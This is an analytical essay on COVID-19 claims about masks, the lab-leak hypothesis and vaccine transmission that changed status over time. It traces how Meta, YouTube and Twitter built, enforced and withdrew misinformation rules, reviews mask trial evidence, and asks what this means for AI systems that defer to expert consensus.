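# COVID-19 claims that changed status, the platform rules built on them, and what they show about AI deference to consensus

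## Background: expert consensus, official guidance and the claims at issue

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the largest social media companies began to decide which statements about a disease their users could post. Until January 2020, Meta (called Facebook until late 2021), which owns Facebook and Instagram, deleted health misinformation mostly post by post, on the advice of local partners. It then started to delete whole categories of claims worldwide, which it later called an extraordinary step (Meta, 2022). YouTube and Twitter (now X) also wrote their own rules. Most of the claims that the three companies banned were false, such as the claims that drinking bleach cures COVID-19, that 5G masts spread it, and that the vaccines make people magnetic.

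Three claims have had a less settled history: that masks do not prevent infection, that the virus first reached people through a research-related accident (the lab-leak hypothesis), and that vaccines do not stop people from passing the virus on. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a notice he kept current as a Facebook vice-president, Rosen (2020) listed the man-made claim for deletion in February 2021. This claim, that people engineered or manufactured the virus, is narrower than the lab-leak hypothesis. A virus collected in nature can also escape from a laboratory, so a person can hold the lab-leak hypothesis and reject the man-made claim.

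Developers of AI systems that answer questions for the public now face a similar choice. They can train, instruct or score a system so that its answers follow expert consensus or an official position (a consensus-bound system). If such a system would have given false or overconfident answers about these three claims, that may be a reason not to build consensus-bound systems, or only a reason to avoid some ways of building them.

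### Evidence, consensus and official position

Evidence is what observations and studies have found. Expert consensus is broad agreement among the researchers who work on a question, as shown by surveys, reviews or joint assessments. An official position is what a named public body states on a given date. People treat the three as interchangeable, and they often do agree.

On 5 June 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, revised its mask guidance in a document that distinguishes the evidence, the experts' view and the official position. One question was whether staff in clinical areas should wear a medical mask for the whole shift wherever the virus was spreading. WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) reports that no study had tested the practice. The great majority of WHO's expert panel supported it anyway, because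 they put a high value on sparing health workers from infection, and WHO issued it as guidance. The panel's agreement is only a rough sign of consensus, because a panel is a small sample of a field.

WHO did something similar for the general public. It wrote that it had no direct evidence on whether universal masking of healthy people prevents infection, but it advised governments to encourage masks in areas of community transmission. Its reasons included studies of spread by people without symptoms, observational evidence from several countries, and the difficulty of keeping a distance on a bus or in a crowded settlement. This was not a contradiction, because advice to act can be sensible without direct evidence if acting is a small burden and the danger is large. But anyone who thought the new advice reflected a new finding would have wrongly supposed that trial results had come in.

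Official positions also depend on factors unrelated to whether a claim is true. WHO's panel considered resources, feasibility, equity and people's preferences, and it worried that public demand would divert medical masks from hospitals. Governments weighed these factors differently. The US Surgeon General pleaded with the public in February 2020 to stop buying masks, while South Korea and Japan were handing them out, as the World Economic Forum (2020) noted. In April, according to Bloomberg's *WHO's Rigid Mask Stance Contrasts With Countries' Advice*, WHO still wanted medical masks kept for health workers, while a growing number of governments recommended masks to everyone. A rule against contradicting "the health authorities" would therefore have had no clear meaning that month.

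YouTube's public statements conflated expert consensus with official guidance. It told Tubefilter (2020), a trade publication for video makers, that it would delete vaccine videos that contradicted the "expert consensus" of WHO and regional medical authorities. In April 2021 it took down a video in which Florida's governor and four scientists argued against masks for children. According to KFF Health News' *Censorship or Misinformation?*, YouTube said the video contradicted the consensus of health authorities on whether masks work. YouTube cited several passages, including a scientist's statement that children should not wear masks, which it said went against official recommendations. That statement is partly a judgement about what is worth doing. The authorities may well have had the stronger case, since KFF Health News cited several studies in favour of masks in schools, but the reason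 YouTube gave for deleting the video was that the speakers had contradicted those authorities.

It is easy to treat "no evidence that X" as "X is false" without noticing. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, read samples of Meta's correspondence with a public health authority. The Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* describes an exchange in which Meta asked whether it was false that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority sent sources and analysis, and concluded that there was no evidence that they do. It added that doctors had reported myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in male adolescents and young adults. Meta's policy allowed it to remove only false claims, so the answer could justify removal only if someone read "no evidence" as "false".

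Whether that reading is fair depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked for an effect. Suppose a person gives a claim even odds before any research. If nobody has run a study that could detect the effect, "no evidence" does not change those odds. If the studies would have detected a real effect nine times in ten and would never report a false one, finding no effect lowers the probability to about 9 per cent (0.05 out of 0.55). The authority that answered Meta could cite analysis, and its conclusion may have justified the stronger word. WHO used almost the same phrase about masks for healthy people in April 2020, when hardly anyone had studied the question for this virus.

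### Why people and machines defer

Deference means accepting a claim because an authority or a body of experts holds it, without weighing the evidence oneself. Everybody does this, mostly with good reason. Researchers published between 100,000 and 200,000 papers on COVID-19 in 2020, according to the count Meta gave the Board, or about four per cent of the world's scientific output. Nobody, including virologists, could have read them all. Following the specialists usually works better than picking out a few papers, provided the specialists have examined the question and report their findings candidly.

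A company has further reasons to defer to health authorities. If it judges scientific claims itself, it needs people competent to do so, and critics will say it is settling science to suit its business. Meta told the Board that it did not itself assess whether health claims were true, and relied on bodies such as WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, went further, saying in a CNN interview quoted by the fact-checking site Gigafact that anything that went against WHO's recommendations would violate YouTube's policy.

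Enforcement relied partly on software from early on. Meta trained classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories, in 19 languages to find likely violations. These classifiers match posts to a list of claims without assessing the evidence on subjects such as masks. Meta drew up the list with advice from health authorities, who had themselves summarised the research. A chatbot can also end up depending on official summaries. Its developer needs an answer key, the set of answers that count as correct in training or testing, and can seldom check each answer against the literature. The developer may instead use official web pages, which are free, public and easy to defend if someone complains.

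When many people and systems rely on one source, its mistakes and delays affect all of them at once. YouTube still warns users that its rules may lag behind new guidance. Someone also has to choose the source, and YouTube's choice has changed. In December 2021, its COVID-19 rules covered content that contradicted local health authorities or WHO, as quoted in *Google-Owned YouTube Threatens To Ban Users Who Question Mask Effectiveness* (2021), an article in the conservative US magazine The Federalist. The current version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* names only local health authorities.

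Platforms acted on what the authorities told them by removing posts, demoting them so that fewer people saw them, or labelling them with a notice or link. Labels varied in what they implied. Meta put a warning screen over posts that an outside fact-checker had rated false, and also demoted them. Its "neutral" labels pointed to official information and went on any post that a classifier took to be about COVID-19, whether true or false. Twitter introduced labels for disputed or misleading tweets in 2020, and its *Updates to our work on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2021) extended them to vaccine claims, alongside removal. Deleting a claim as misinformation commits a company to the view that the claim is false, whereas adding a link to an official page commits it to very little.

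### How a claim changes status

The status of a claim is whether people treat it as established, open, unsupported or false at a given date. Most changes are smaller than a move from false to true. According to Fortune (2021), Facebook stopped deleting claims that the virus was man-made on 26 May 2021, as President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate its origin. Rosen gave "ongoing investigations" as a reason. An investigation is a reason to treat a question as open, but it isn't evidence for either answer.

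There are four ways in which status can change, and they reflect differently on the people who deferred.

New evidence can change official advice. WHO changed its mask advice in June 2020 based partly on studies of people who spread the virus before they had symptoms, or without ever having any. If people who feel well can infect others, there is more reason for them to wear masks. People who had relied on a fair summary of the earlier evidence did nothing wrong and only needed to notice the update.

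A true statement can also stop being true because the world changes, without anyone having made a mistake. In January 2020 health experts put the fatality rate among known cases at around 2 per cent. By the middle of 2022 vaccines and a new variant, Omicron, had made the disease less deadly, as Meta pointed out to the Board. A figure for how often a disease kills, or how well a vaccine blocks infection, needs a date because it describes one version of a virus in one population.

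It is more damaging if the authority overstated the evidence to begin with. Rereading the existing studies is then enough to show that they never supported such a confident claim, and a careful reader of those studies would have done better at the time than someone who trusted the summary. Overstatement can run in either direction. "Masks do not help the public" and "masks certainly help the public" both went beyond the evidence WHO had in the spring of 2020.

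Finally, the rule may have been broader than the evidence supported. The Board observed that some of the roughly 80 claims on Meta's list were narrow, such as the claim that distancing orders were a cover for installing 5G equipment, and that others were broad, such as the claim that distancing does not help prevent spread. When YouTube widened its vaccine policy in September 2021, 9to5Google (2021) reported that the platform would delete claims that vaccines do not reduce transmission or contraction of disease. That wording covered every approved vaccine, regardless of the variant or the time since the last dose. YouTube later narrowed one of its COVID-19 vaccine rules from the risk of contracting the disease to the risk of serious illness or death, according to Jaeger, who compared two versions for the conservative outlet The Post Millennial. Where a rule was too broad, the health authorities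 may have been right throughout, and the error was made by whoever turned their advice into a rule.

A platform can also drop a rule when the claim's status has not changed. YouTube attributes the retirement of its last separate COVID-19 rules to the reduced burden of disease, which has no bearing on whether the banned statements were true. TheBlaze, another conservative outlet, noticed that YouTube had quietly deleted its bans on claiming that masks are dangerous or that they play no role in preventing COVID-19, but the deletion is not evidence about masks.

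The sections on masks, the lab-leak hypothesis and vaccine transmission identify which of these four causes apply to each claim. More than one can apply.

### The three claims by date

| Claim | Date | Official position, or authority the platform relied on | Platform treatment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | April 2020 | WHO: no evidence that masks protect healthy people in the community | Facebook deletes claims that risk imminent physical harm, such as bleach cures | Bloomberg; Rosen |
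| Masks | June 2020 | WHO: governments should encourage public masking where the virus is spreading | Twitter labels disputed or misleading tweets | WHO; Twitter |
| Masks | April 2021 | CDC: children aged two and over should wear masks | YouTube deletes the Florida governor's video | KFF Health News |
| Masks | June 2022 | Health experts advising Meta: denying that masks work puts people at risk | Meta deletes claims that a properly worn mask does not help prevent spread | Meta |
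| Lab leak | January 2020 | WHO: web page on the virus gives much of its space to Asian "wet markets" | Meta's first rules concentrate on cures, precautions and access to care | Meta |
| Lab leak | 8 February 2021 | WHO among the bodies that Facebook consulted | Facebook begins to delete the man-made claim | Rosen |
| Lab leak | 26 May 2021 | US president orders an intelligence inquiry into the origin | Facebook stops deleting the man-made claim | Fortune; Rosen |
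| Vaccine transmission | 8 February 2021 | WHO among the bodies that Facebook consulted | Facebook deletes claims that vaccines do not prevent the disease they target | Rosen |
| Vaccine transmission | 29 September 2021 | WHO and regional medical authorities, cited by YouTube since 2020 | YouTube deletes claims that vaccines do not reduce transmission | Tubefilter; 9to5Google |
| Vaccine transmission | June 2022 | CDC: COVID-19 vaccines are safe and effective | Meta's efficacy rule refers to severe illness and death | Meta |
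| Vaccine transmission | Current | Local health authorities, cited by YouTube | YouTube's example of a banned efficacy claim concerns severity of illness | YouTube |

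## The documents: how Meta, YouTube and Twitter wrote, enforced and withdrew their rules

Meta's procedure is the best documented of the three, because Meta asked the Oversight Board to advise on it. Meta described its rules in its June 2022 request, and the Board sent back 50 written questions. Meta answered 40 fully and 10 partly. The 10 were about figures by region and language, internal research on which measures worked, and how the company had weighed conflicting advice. The Board then published its advice in *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023). YouTube and Twitter answered to no such body, so outsiders know less about how they chose the claims they banned.

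### How Meta put a claim on its list

Before the pandemic, Meta had twice removed false health claims, each time in one country and for a limited period. In June 2019 it removed false claims about the polio vaccine in Pakistan, after a series of deadly attacks on health workers giving it. In December 2019 it removed nine vaccine hoaxes in Samoa during a measles outbreak. WHO and UNICEF advised the company both times, and Meta told the Board that their information allowed it to connect the false claims to physical harm.

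The policy that Meta adopted on 28 January 2020 applied the same method to the whole world. Meta would delete a claim only if three conditions held:

- there was a public health emergency;
- a leading global health organisation or a local health authority told Meta that the claim was false;
- such a body also told Meta that the claim could directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm.

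Meta relied on WHO to determine whether there was an emergency, and would turn to local authorities only if WHO had made no assessment. WHO declared an international emergency two days after Meta adopted the policy.

Meta left judgements of truth to the authorities, but the correspondence the Board read suggests that the company still influenced what went on the list. Meta's staff watched the platforms for claims that were spreading, worded them and sent them to an authority to assess. The authorities answered Meta's questions rather than drawing up the list themselves, and such answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. An authority might readily confirm that "masks do nothing" is false but hesitate over "masks make little difference in practice".

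The exchange about heart attacks shows how much the wording of a rule could matter. The authority's conclusion that there was "no evidence" concerned only heart attacks. But when Meta asked whether the claim could lead people to refuse vaccination, the authority replied that unfounded fear of heart attacks "or other heart conditions" could, so its answer on harm covered more than its answer on falsity. Those other conditions include myocarditis, and the authority had itself mentioned reports of it. Meta could therefore ban the claim that the vaccines cause heart attacks and stay within the advice, but banning the claim that they can damage the heart would go beyond it. Somebody at Meta had to choose between such wordings, and needed some medical understanding to choose well.

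The harm condition caused disputes too. In January 2021 the Board overturned the deletion of a French post claiming that the anti-malarial drug hydroxychloroquine, combined with an antibiotic, cured COVID-19. The Board's experts pointed out that the drugs required a prescription in France, so it was unclear how the post would cause imminent harm. Facebook restored the post but kept its rule, because WHO and other authorities had advised it that people who believe in a cure are less likely to keep their distance or wear a mask. Facebook was considering the possible effect of the message repeated across its platform, while the Board was considering only one post. Facebook's argument is reasonable as public health, but it uses the word "imminent" very loosely.

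### What the list covered

By June 2022 the claims on the list fell into five groups: the existence and severity of COVID-19, transmission and immunity, guaranteed cures or protection, good health practices, and access to health services. Many of the claims were false by any standard. Meta deleted posts saying that nobody had died of COVID-19, that hospitals were killing patients to sell their organs, that masks contained harmful worms, and that the vaccines contained microchips.

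Other entries were harder to defend as written. Meta banned claims that COVID-19 "can be transmitted from anything other than human-to-human transmission". Read literally, this covered the true statement that farmed mink in the Netherlands and Denmark had infected people in 2020. Meta probably had other claims in mind, since the same group of rules included the 5G theory. The list also banned the claim that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved no COVID-19 vaccine. That claim was false in June 2022 but had been true until August 2021, when the FDA moved the first vaccine from emergency authorisation to full approval. Such a list needs regular checking even if every entry was correct when written.

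Exemptions made the policy less restrictive than the list alone suggests. According to the Oversight Board, Meta left up jokes, political statements such as "COVID mandates don't work", and posts that asked questions or expressed uncertainty. A user could ask whether vaccines cause autism but could not assert that they do. Users could also describe what had happened to a specific, named person, if they made no general claim and did not urge others to act on it. These distinctions are hard to apply to millions of posts. The American Civil Liberties Union told the Board that Meta would stifle legitimate speech because it could not reliably separate opinion and experience from assertions of fact.

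A post that Meta left up could still lose much of its audience. Meta demoted several kinds of vaccine content that broke no rule, including alarmist posts, criticism of people who chose vaccination, and shocking stories about "potentially true events" that raised safety concerns. Health experts had advised Meta that such content could make people hesitate to get vaccinated. An accurate account of a young man's myocarditis could fall into this group. The experts may well have been right about how readers would react, but Meta was now deferring to them about which true statements people should see less often, rather than about what was true.

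### Enforcement and appeals

Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of content from Facebook and Instagram as COVID-19 misinformation. It restored 1.3 million of them (4.8 per cent) after appeals.

The 1.3 million restorations don't give Meta's error rate, because Meta reviewed objections to removals only when it had the capacity, and many people would not have objected at all. If every restoration corrected a mistake, 1.3 million is the minimum number of wrongful removals, and the true number could be much higher. The figure also includes only mistakes under Meta's own rules, so it cannot show how often Meta deleted something that was true or unsettled. A moderator who deleted a post in March 2021 for calling the virus man-made was applying the rule correctly, and a perfect appeals system would have upheld the deletion.

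Meta also could not tell the Board how common COVID-19 misinformation was on its platforms. It said its definition had changed too often to compare periods before and after the policy. It did have figures for three weeks of March 2022, when COVID-19 posts made up 1 to 2 per cent of views of Facebook posts in the United States. Meta estimated that about 0.1 per cent of those views were of content that broke its rules, or one or two in every 100,000 views overall. By then Meta had been deleting such content for two years, so the share could have been low because the deletions had worked or because it had never been common.

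Plenty of false content stayed up. In March 2021 the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported on Earthley, a wellness company that had published a post promoting an elderberry elixir as a way to fight off the virus. The US Federal Trade Commission had mentioned the post in a warning letter. Almost a year later the company was still spreading false information about COVID-19 and the vaccines on its Facebook page, and it avoided moderation by misspelling "vaccine".

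Meta also treated some of its most prominent users more leniently. It did not let its fact-checkers rate posts by politicians, and it gave posts by selected celebrities, officials and companies a second human review before removing them. In every region, people the Board consulted named politicians among the main spreaders of false claims.

The Board considered whether labels and fact-checks could replace deletion. Meta said that fact-checkers never reached the overwhelming majority of posts in their queue, and that it could not expand the programme because it did not control the fact-checking organisations. This is the best practical argument for deleting posts. Software can act on a list of claims within minutes, whereas a fact-checker has to read the post, investigate it and write an article. But the software is fast because nobody checks the evidence again, so if a claim is on the list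 by mistake, every post that matches it is wrongly removed.

### The parallel rules at YouTube and Twitter

YouTube published its COVID-19 medical misinformation policy in May 2020 and added vaccine claims that October. Facebook followed in December (Isenberg, 2020, *Facebook to Take Down False Claims About COVID-19 Vaccines*, summarizing a Reuters report). In September 2021 YouTube extended its rules to all approved vaccines. YouTube closes a channel that receives three strikes for rule violations within 90 days, so a creator who repeatedly contradicted official guidance could lose every video, including those on other subjects.

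Twitter relied more on labels, and from March 2021 it combined them with strikes. One strike had no effect on the account. Two or three strikes locked it for 12 hours, four locked it for a week, and five or more led to permanent suspension. Meta's penalties also accumulated, according to the Oversight Board. After a certain number of strikes, Meta stopped recommending an account, stopped letting it earn money, and showed visitors a notice that the account had shared misinformation.

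Under these penalties, someone who kept posting a banned claim that later became an open question might have lost their account before the platform withdrew the rule. Withdrawing a rule lets people make the claim from then on, but those who lost their accounts and audiences don't get them back unless the company restores them.

### Rules that changed with the evidence or the disease

Meta told the Board that it had changed its position on at least two of the claims it removed. One was about the origin of the virus, which Facebook stopped treating as settled in May 2021, and the other about the death rate from COVID-19. The Board attributed these changes to new information and to the evolution of the disease, and the second reason fits the claim about the death rate.

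Two changes in a list of about 80 claims is not many, which supports the view that most of the list was sound. But "at least two" is a minimum, and outsiders could not check it because Meta added, removed and reworded claims between March 2020 and October 2022 without keeping a public, dated log of the changes. A user whose post was removed could read the current list but could not easily find out what it had contained on the day of the post. The Board recommended a log in April 2023. In its published replies to the Board, *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, Meta agreed only to consider ways to keep the page current while still showing the retired claims.

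Meta also did little to find out whether other claims still belonged on its list. The Board asked whether the company had reassessed the list in light of the vaccines, the milder variants and the better information that Meta had described in its request. Meta replied that it had nothing to suggest that the remaining claims were no longer false or harmful. But it had not gone back to the health authorities or consulted other experts about individual claims, and said it had turned to the Board instead to save time. Because Meta had not asked them, its lack of contrary evidence does little to show that the claims were still false or harmful.

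Meta's mistake was failing to keep its rules up to date, more than deferring to the authorities. The authorities may have changed their minds about some claims and never had occasion to tell Meta. A company that defers to experts on an unsettled question has to keep asking them, and the Board wanted Meta to do this on a published schedule, such as every three or six months. It also wanted Meta to hear from scientists who disagreed with the authorities. Meta accepted one related proposal, agreeing to explain that "false" meant false according to the best evidence available when it last re-evaluated the policy.

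### Rules that ended with the emergency

The Board nevertheless advised Meta to keep deleting the listed claims for as long as WHO's emergency lasted. Its members disagreed and called the opinion a compromise. The main argument for continuing was that the pandemic's course was uneven across countries. In mid-2022 about 80 per cent of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with 13 per cent in low-income countries. Meta insisted on one global set of rules, so any relaxation for American users would also have applied in countries where few people had a vaccine or a reliable source of information. The Khazanah Research Institute, a policy institute in Malaysia, argued that a global rule should err on the side of caution. Others the Board consulted feared that deletion would stifle debate about measures such as masks and distancing.

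If Meta kept its rules, the Board wanted it to review each of the 80 claims. Meta never did the review. WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, about two weeks after the Board published its opinion, and Meta replied that the recommendation had assumed a continuing emergency. On 16 June, Meta announced in an update to *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies* (Clegg, 2022) that the rules would no longer apply globally. They remained only in countries that still had their own emergency, where Meta would act only on posts reported to it. The United States was not one of those countries, according to Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*.

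Meta was not admitting that the banned claims were true when it ended its list, just as YouTube was not when it deleted its mask rules. Meta also can't cite the end of the list as evidence that its judgements had held up, because it skipped the review that might have shown this.

YouTube withdrew its rules more gradually. In August 2023 it folded many of its COVID-19 and vaccine rules into a general policy on medical misinformation, and by December 2024 it had retired the last separate COVID-19 rules. YouTube's explanation, that the disease had become less of a burden, is plausible as a partial reason. But the last rules stayed in force for about a year and a half after WHO ended the emergency, so the end of the emergency does not explain why YouTube dropped them when it did. The US presidential election had taken place a month earlier, which suggests a connection but does not show that the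 election was the cause.

### Rules that ended with a change of owner or of politics

Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 policy on 23 November 2022, less than a month after Elon Musk bought the company. It announced this in a short note on its website and cited no new research. WHO's emergency declaration stayed in force for more than five months afterward. Musk had objected to Twitter's moderation before he bought the company, and this is a more likely reason for the decision than the evidence or the state of the pandemic. When Meta relaxed its rules the next summer, SlashGear's *Meta Is The Latest Platform To Scale Back Its COVID-19 Misinformation Policy* noted that other platforms had already done so.

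In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections (Associated Press, *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes*, 2025). This decision was separate from the end of the COVID-19 rules, as Meta had stopped deleting the listed claims in the United States a year and a half earlier. The 2025 decision ended the system that rated, labelled and demoted false posts Meta had left up. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, a critical account of the change, reported that Meta also shut down the systems it had used to limit the reach of false stories in the country.

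Meta openly gave political reasons for ending fact-checking. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. According to Good Morning America, he also described the recent elections as a "cultural tipping point" towards speech. OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025) reports that a reporter asked Donald Trump, then president-elect, whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's threats against him, and Trump answered "Probably". Trump had an interest in taking the credit, so his answer is weak evidence of Zuckerberg's motives. Zuckerberg may simply have believed what he said about bias, and neither explanation depends on any finding about COVID-19.

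In September 2025 Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that creators would get a chance to return if YouTube had closed their channels for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 or election rules that it no longer had. YouTube did not review the videos to see which claims had turned out to be reasonable, so a creator who had promoted a fake cure and one who had questioned masks for children could both apply. This is fair in that it treats everyone alike, but any repair of the harm done to people who were right is incidental.

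### The dispute over government pressure

It matters how much of this moderation governments asked for. If officials pressed a platform to delete posts that broke none of its rules, those deletions reflected what the government wanted and are weak evidence of deference to experts.

The most useful evidence would be a record of the government requests. The Board asked Meta to publish one showing the number of requests from each country and agency and what Meta did about them. It had heard concerns that governments used the pandemic to silence critics and control discussion of where the virus came from. Meta replied in 2023 that it already reported the content it restricted under local law, and that its teams were not prioritizing more detailed reporting. Those reports leave out a common kind of request, in which an official points out that a post breaks the platform's own rules but makes no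 legal demand. The Board made a similar recommendation in a separate case. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta marked that recommendation as complete but only partly implemented.

Without such a record, the dispute rests on letters and testimony. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressured Meta in 2021 to remove some COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that Meta had not objected more openly, but wrote that the decisions to remove content were Meta's own. Alphabet made a similar complaint to the same committee in September 2025. It wrote that officials had pressed the company about COVID-19 videos that did not break its rules, and that YouTube had continued to develop and enforce its policies independently.

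Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the committee, responded to Alphabet by citing interviews in which its own employees had told the committee that the administration did not coerce them. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can still make its own decisions when officials press it hard. The companies and the employees also had reasons to slant their accounts. The companies were writing to a committee whose Republican majority had spent years investigating them, and Alphabet wrote after a new administration had taken office. Any employees who had given in to the White House would have been reluctant to admit it.

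Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials for pressuring platforms to suppress speech, including speech about COVID-19. A district court and an appeals court largely agreed with them, but the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case, because they had not shown that the government was likely to have caused the restrictions on their posts or would cause more. The majority observed that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun before much of their contact with officials. The three dissenting justices thought the officials had unlawfully coerced Facebook. Because the case ended on standing, the Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

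On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order that forbids federal officials from taking part in unconstitutional restrictions on speech. In the preamble, he accuses the previous administration of coercing the platforms. This accusation is one side's position in the dispute, and no court had to test the evidence for it.

Meta adopted its policy in January 2020 and YouTube in May 2020, during Trump's first term, so pressure from the Biden administration cannot explain why the rules existed. It could explain why they became stricter in 2021. Facebook added the claim that the virus was man-made and several vaccine claims to its policy less than three weeks after President Biden took office. Rosen attributed the additions to consultations with WHO and other health organisations, and Facebook had already started deleting false claims about COVID-19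 vaccines in December 2020. The timing fits both explanations, and both could be partly true.

### What remained in force in 2026

The COVID-19 lists are gone, but Meta still has rules on vaccines. Under the version of its *Misinformation* policy in force in August 2026, the company deletes claims that vaccines cause autism or sudden infant death, that vaccines are toxic or dangerous, and that catching a disease is safer than being vaccinated against it. It also deletes posts that promote drinking bleach as a cure. Meta banned these claims during the pandemic and has kept the bans through two changes of direction on moderation.

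Meta still deletes the claim that vaccines do not prevent the diseases they target, but it now makes an exception for saying that the COVID-19, flu and malaria vaccines do not stop a person from catching those infections. Its example of a permitted post adds that this is why people still need to keep their distance and wear masks. The statement it now allows would have been a violation under the February 2021 wording. The exception changes what Meta treats as false, and unlike the withdrawals of 2023 and 2025, it applies to one specific claim.

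Meta still uses fact-checkers to rate posts outside the United States, while American users get Community Notes. In *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, Čejková (2026) interprets the successive versions of Meta's standards as a move from deleting content towards labelling it and letting users judge. YouTube has its general medical policy, and X relies on Community Notes.

Meta has also kept its emergency rule. If health authorities conclude that a claim is false and likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, Meta will again remove it for as long as the emergency lasts. The rule currently lists no claims and sets no timetable for asking the authorities whether they still hold that view.

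## Trials and reviews: do masks reduce infection?

Health authorities reversed their advice on public masking between February and June 2020, before anyone had finished a trial of masks against COVID-19. Researchers have since completed several trials, which tested different things. People on both sides of the argument have drawn firmer conclusions than the results support.

### How official advice reversed

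On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, wrote on Twitter that masks were not effective in preventing the general public from catching the virus, and warned that a shortage would put health workers and their communities at risk. The CDC was then advising masks only for people who were ill and those looking after them. On 3 April it began to recommend cloth face coverings where people could not easily keep their distance, because new studies had shown that people without symptoms could pass on the virus. It asked the public to leave surgical masks and respirators (tight-fitting masks, such as the N95, that filter fine airborne particles) for health workers.

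On 8 April the European Union's disease agency suggested that countries could consider community masking, especially in busy, closed spaces, according to *Evidence summary for face mask use by healthy people in the community* (2020), a review by HIQA, Ireland's health-standards authority. WHO, which waited until June to suggest community masking, had cited a lack of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and a fear that masks would give people a false sense of security.

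There was a real shortage of masks. Kamata, Ohmagari and Tokuda noted in May 2020, in *Universal public use of surgical mask and respiratory viral infection*, that mask prices had surged in many countries. Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known adviser on infectious disease, said in June 2020 that officials had been worried about supplies for health workers. That was a good reason to ask the public not to buy masks, but it did not justify saying that masks did not work. Adams had given the public both messages at once.

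Critics saw a contradiction in calling masks useless to the public and vital to nurses. Part of the answer is that nurses spend whole shifts close to infected patients, and that the evidence for masks was stronger in hospitals than elsewhere. Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical trials, rapidly updated its review of masks when the pandemic began. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* reports that the reviewers kept only 14 randomised trials and dropped every other kind of mask study. Only one of the 14 was about the public wearing masks in the community, and it did not concern COVID-19. The reviewers found no firm evidence that masks work, which would have justified Adams in saying that nobody knew whether they did.

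The reversal therefore had two of the four causes of a change in status. Adams had overstated the evidence in February, and the discovery that people without symptoms could spread the virus was new evidence.

### Filtration and observational studies

Masks filter particles. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, tested the masks they gave to villagers in Bangladesh. The surgical masks filtered out 95 per cent of particles and the cloth masks 37 per cent. After ten washes with soap, the surgical masks still filtered out 76 per cent. These figures are for the material alone, and air also leaks around the edges of a mask. Cloth masks leak less because they sit closer to the face, but this makes up for only part of the difference in filtration.

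Because a well-fitted surgical mask filters the air, it is hard to believe that it has no effect on infection. But filtration alone doesn't establish how large the effect is, because people take their masks off to eat and often catch the virus from someone they live with.

Observational studies compare people who chose to wear masks with people who chose not to. In *Social Distancing, Mask Use, and Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus*, a study of a Brazilian city in the spring of 2020, people who reported wearing masks when they went out had an 87 per cent lower risk of symptomatic infection. A German study cited in *Face masks and COVID-19* estimated a 45 per cent reduction in transmission, although other measures introduced at the same time may account for some of it.

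Elgersma, Fretheim and colleagues (2023), in *Association between face mask use and risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, found the opposite. Among 3,209 people in Norway, those who almost always wore a mask reported 40 per cent more COVID-19 than those who almost never did. The researchers thought it likelier that the two groups differed in ways the survey had missed than that masks cause infection. For instance, people who expect to be exposed to the virus may be more likely to wear a mask. The same problem can exaggerate a benefit, since people who wear masks may also avoid crowds. The Brazilian researchers adjusted for several such differences, but 87 per cent is still a suspiciously large effect for everyday masks.

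### Does a mask protect its wearer?

A randomised trial avoids this problem, because chance spreads cautious and careless people evenly across the groups. The first such trial for COVID-19 was DANMASK-19, reported by Bundgaard, Bundgaard and colleagues in *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures*. It took place in Denmark in April and May 2020, when fewer than 5 per cent of people there wore masks outside hospitals. The researchers gave 3,030 adults 50 surgical masks each and advised them to wear one whenever they were out among other people. Another 2,994 adults received no such advice. In all, 4,862 people completed the study.

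After a month, 42 people in the mask group (1.8 per cent) and 53 in the control group (2.1 per cent) had caught the virus. A gap this small could easily arise by chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a 46 per cent reduction in infections to a 23 per cent increase.

The interval is wide because the researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the risk, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which they calculated would take 4,636 people. By the same method, a trial would need about 35,000 people to have an equal chance of detecting a reduction of one fifth. Given the DANMASK-19 results, a very large benefit to the wearer is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

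The results may also understate a real effect. Only 46 per cent of the mask group wore their masks as recommended throughout, though another 47 per cent mostly did. The researchers relied largely on a home antibody test that had wrongly flagged about 0.5 per cent of uninfected people in an earlier check. At that rate, about a dozen of the positive results in each group could have been false. Among participants who followed the mask instructions exactly, 2.0 per cent were infected, hardly fewer than in the control group. Sceptics can cite this as evidence against a hidden effect, though the comparison includes only 22 infections from the mask group.

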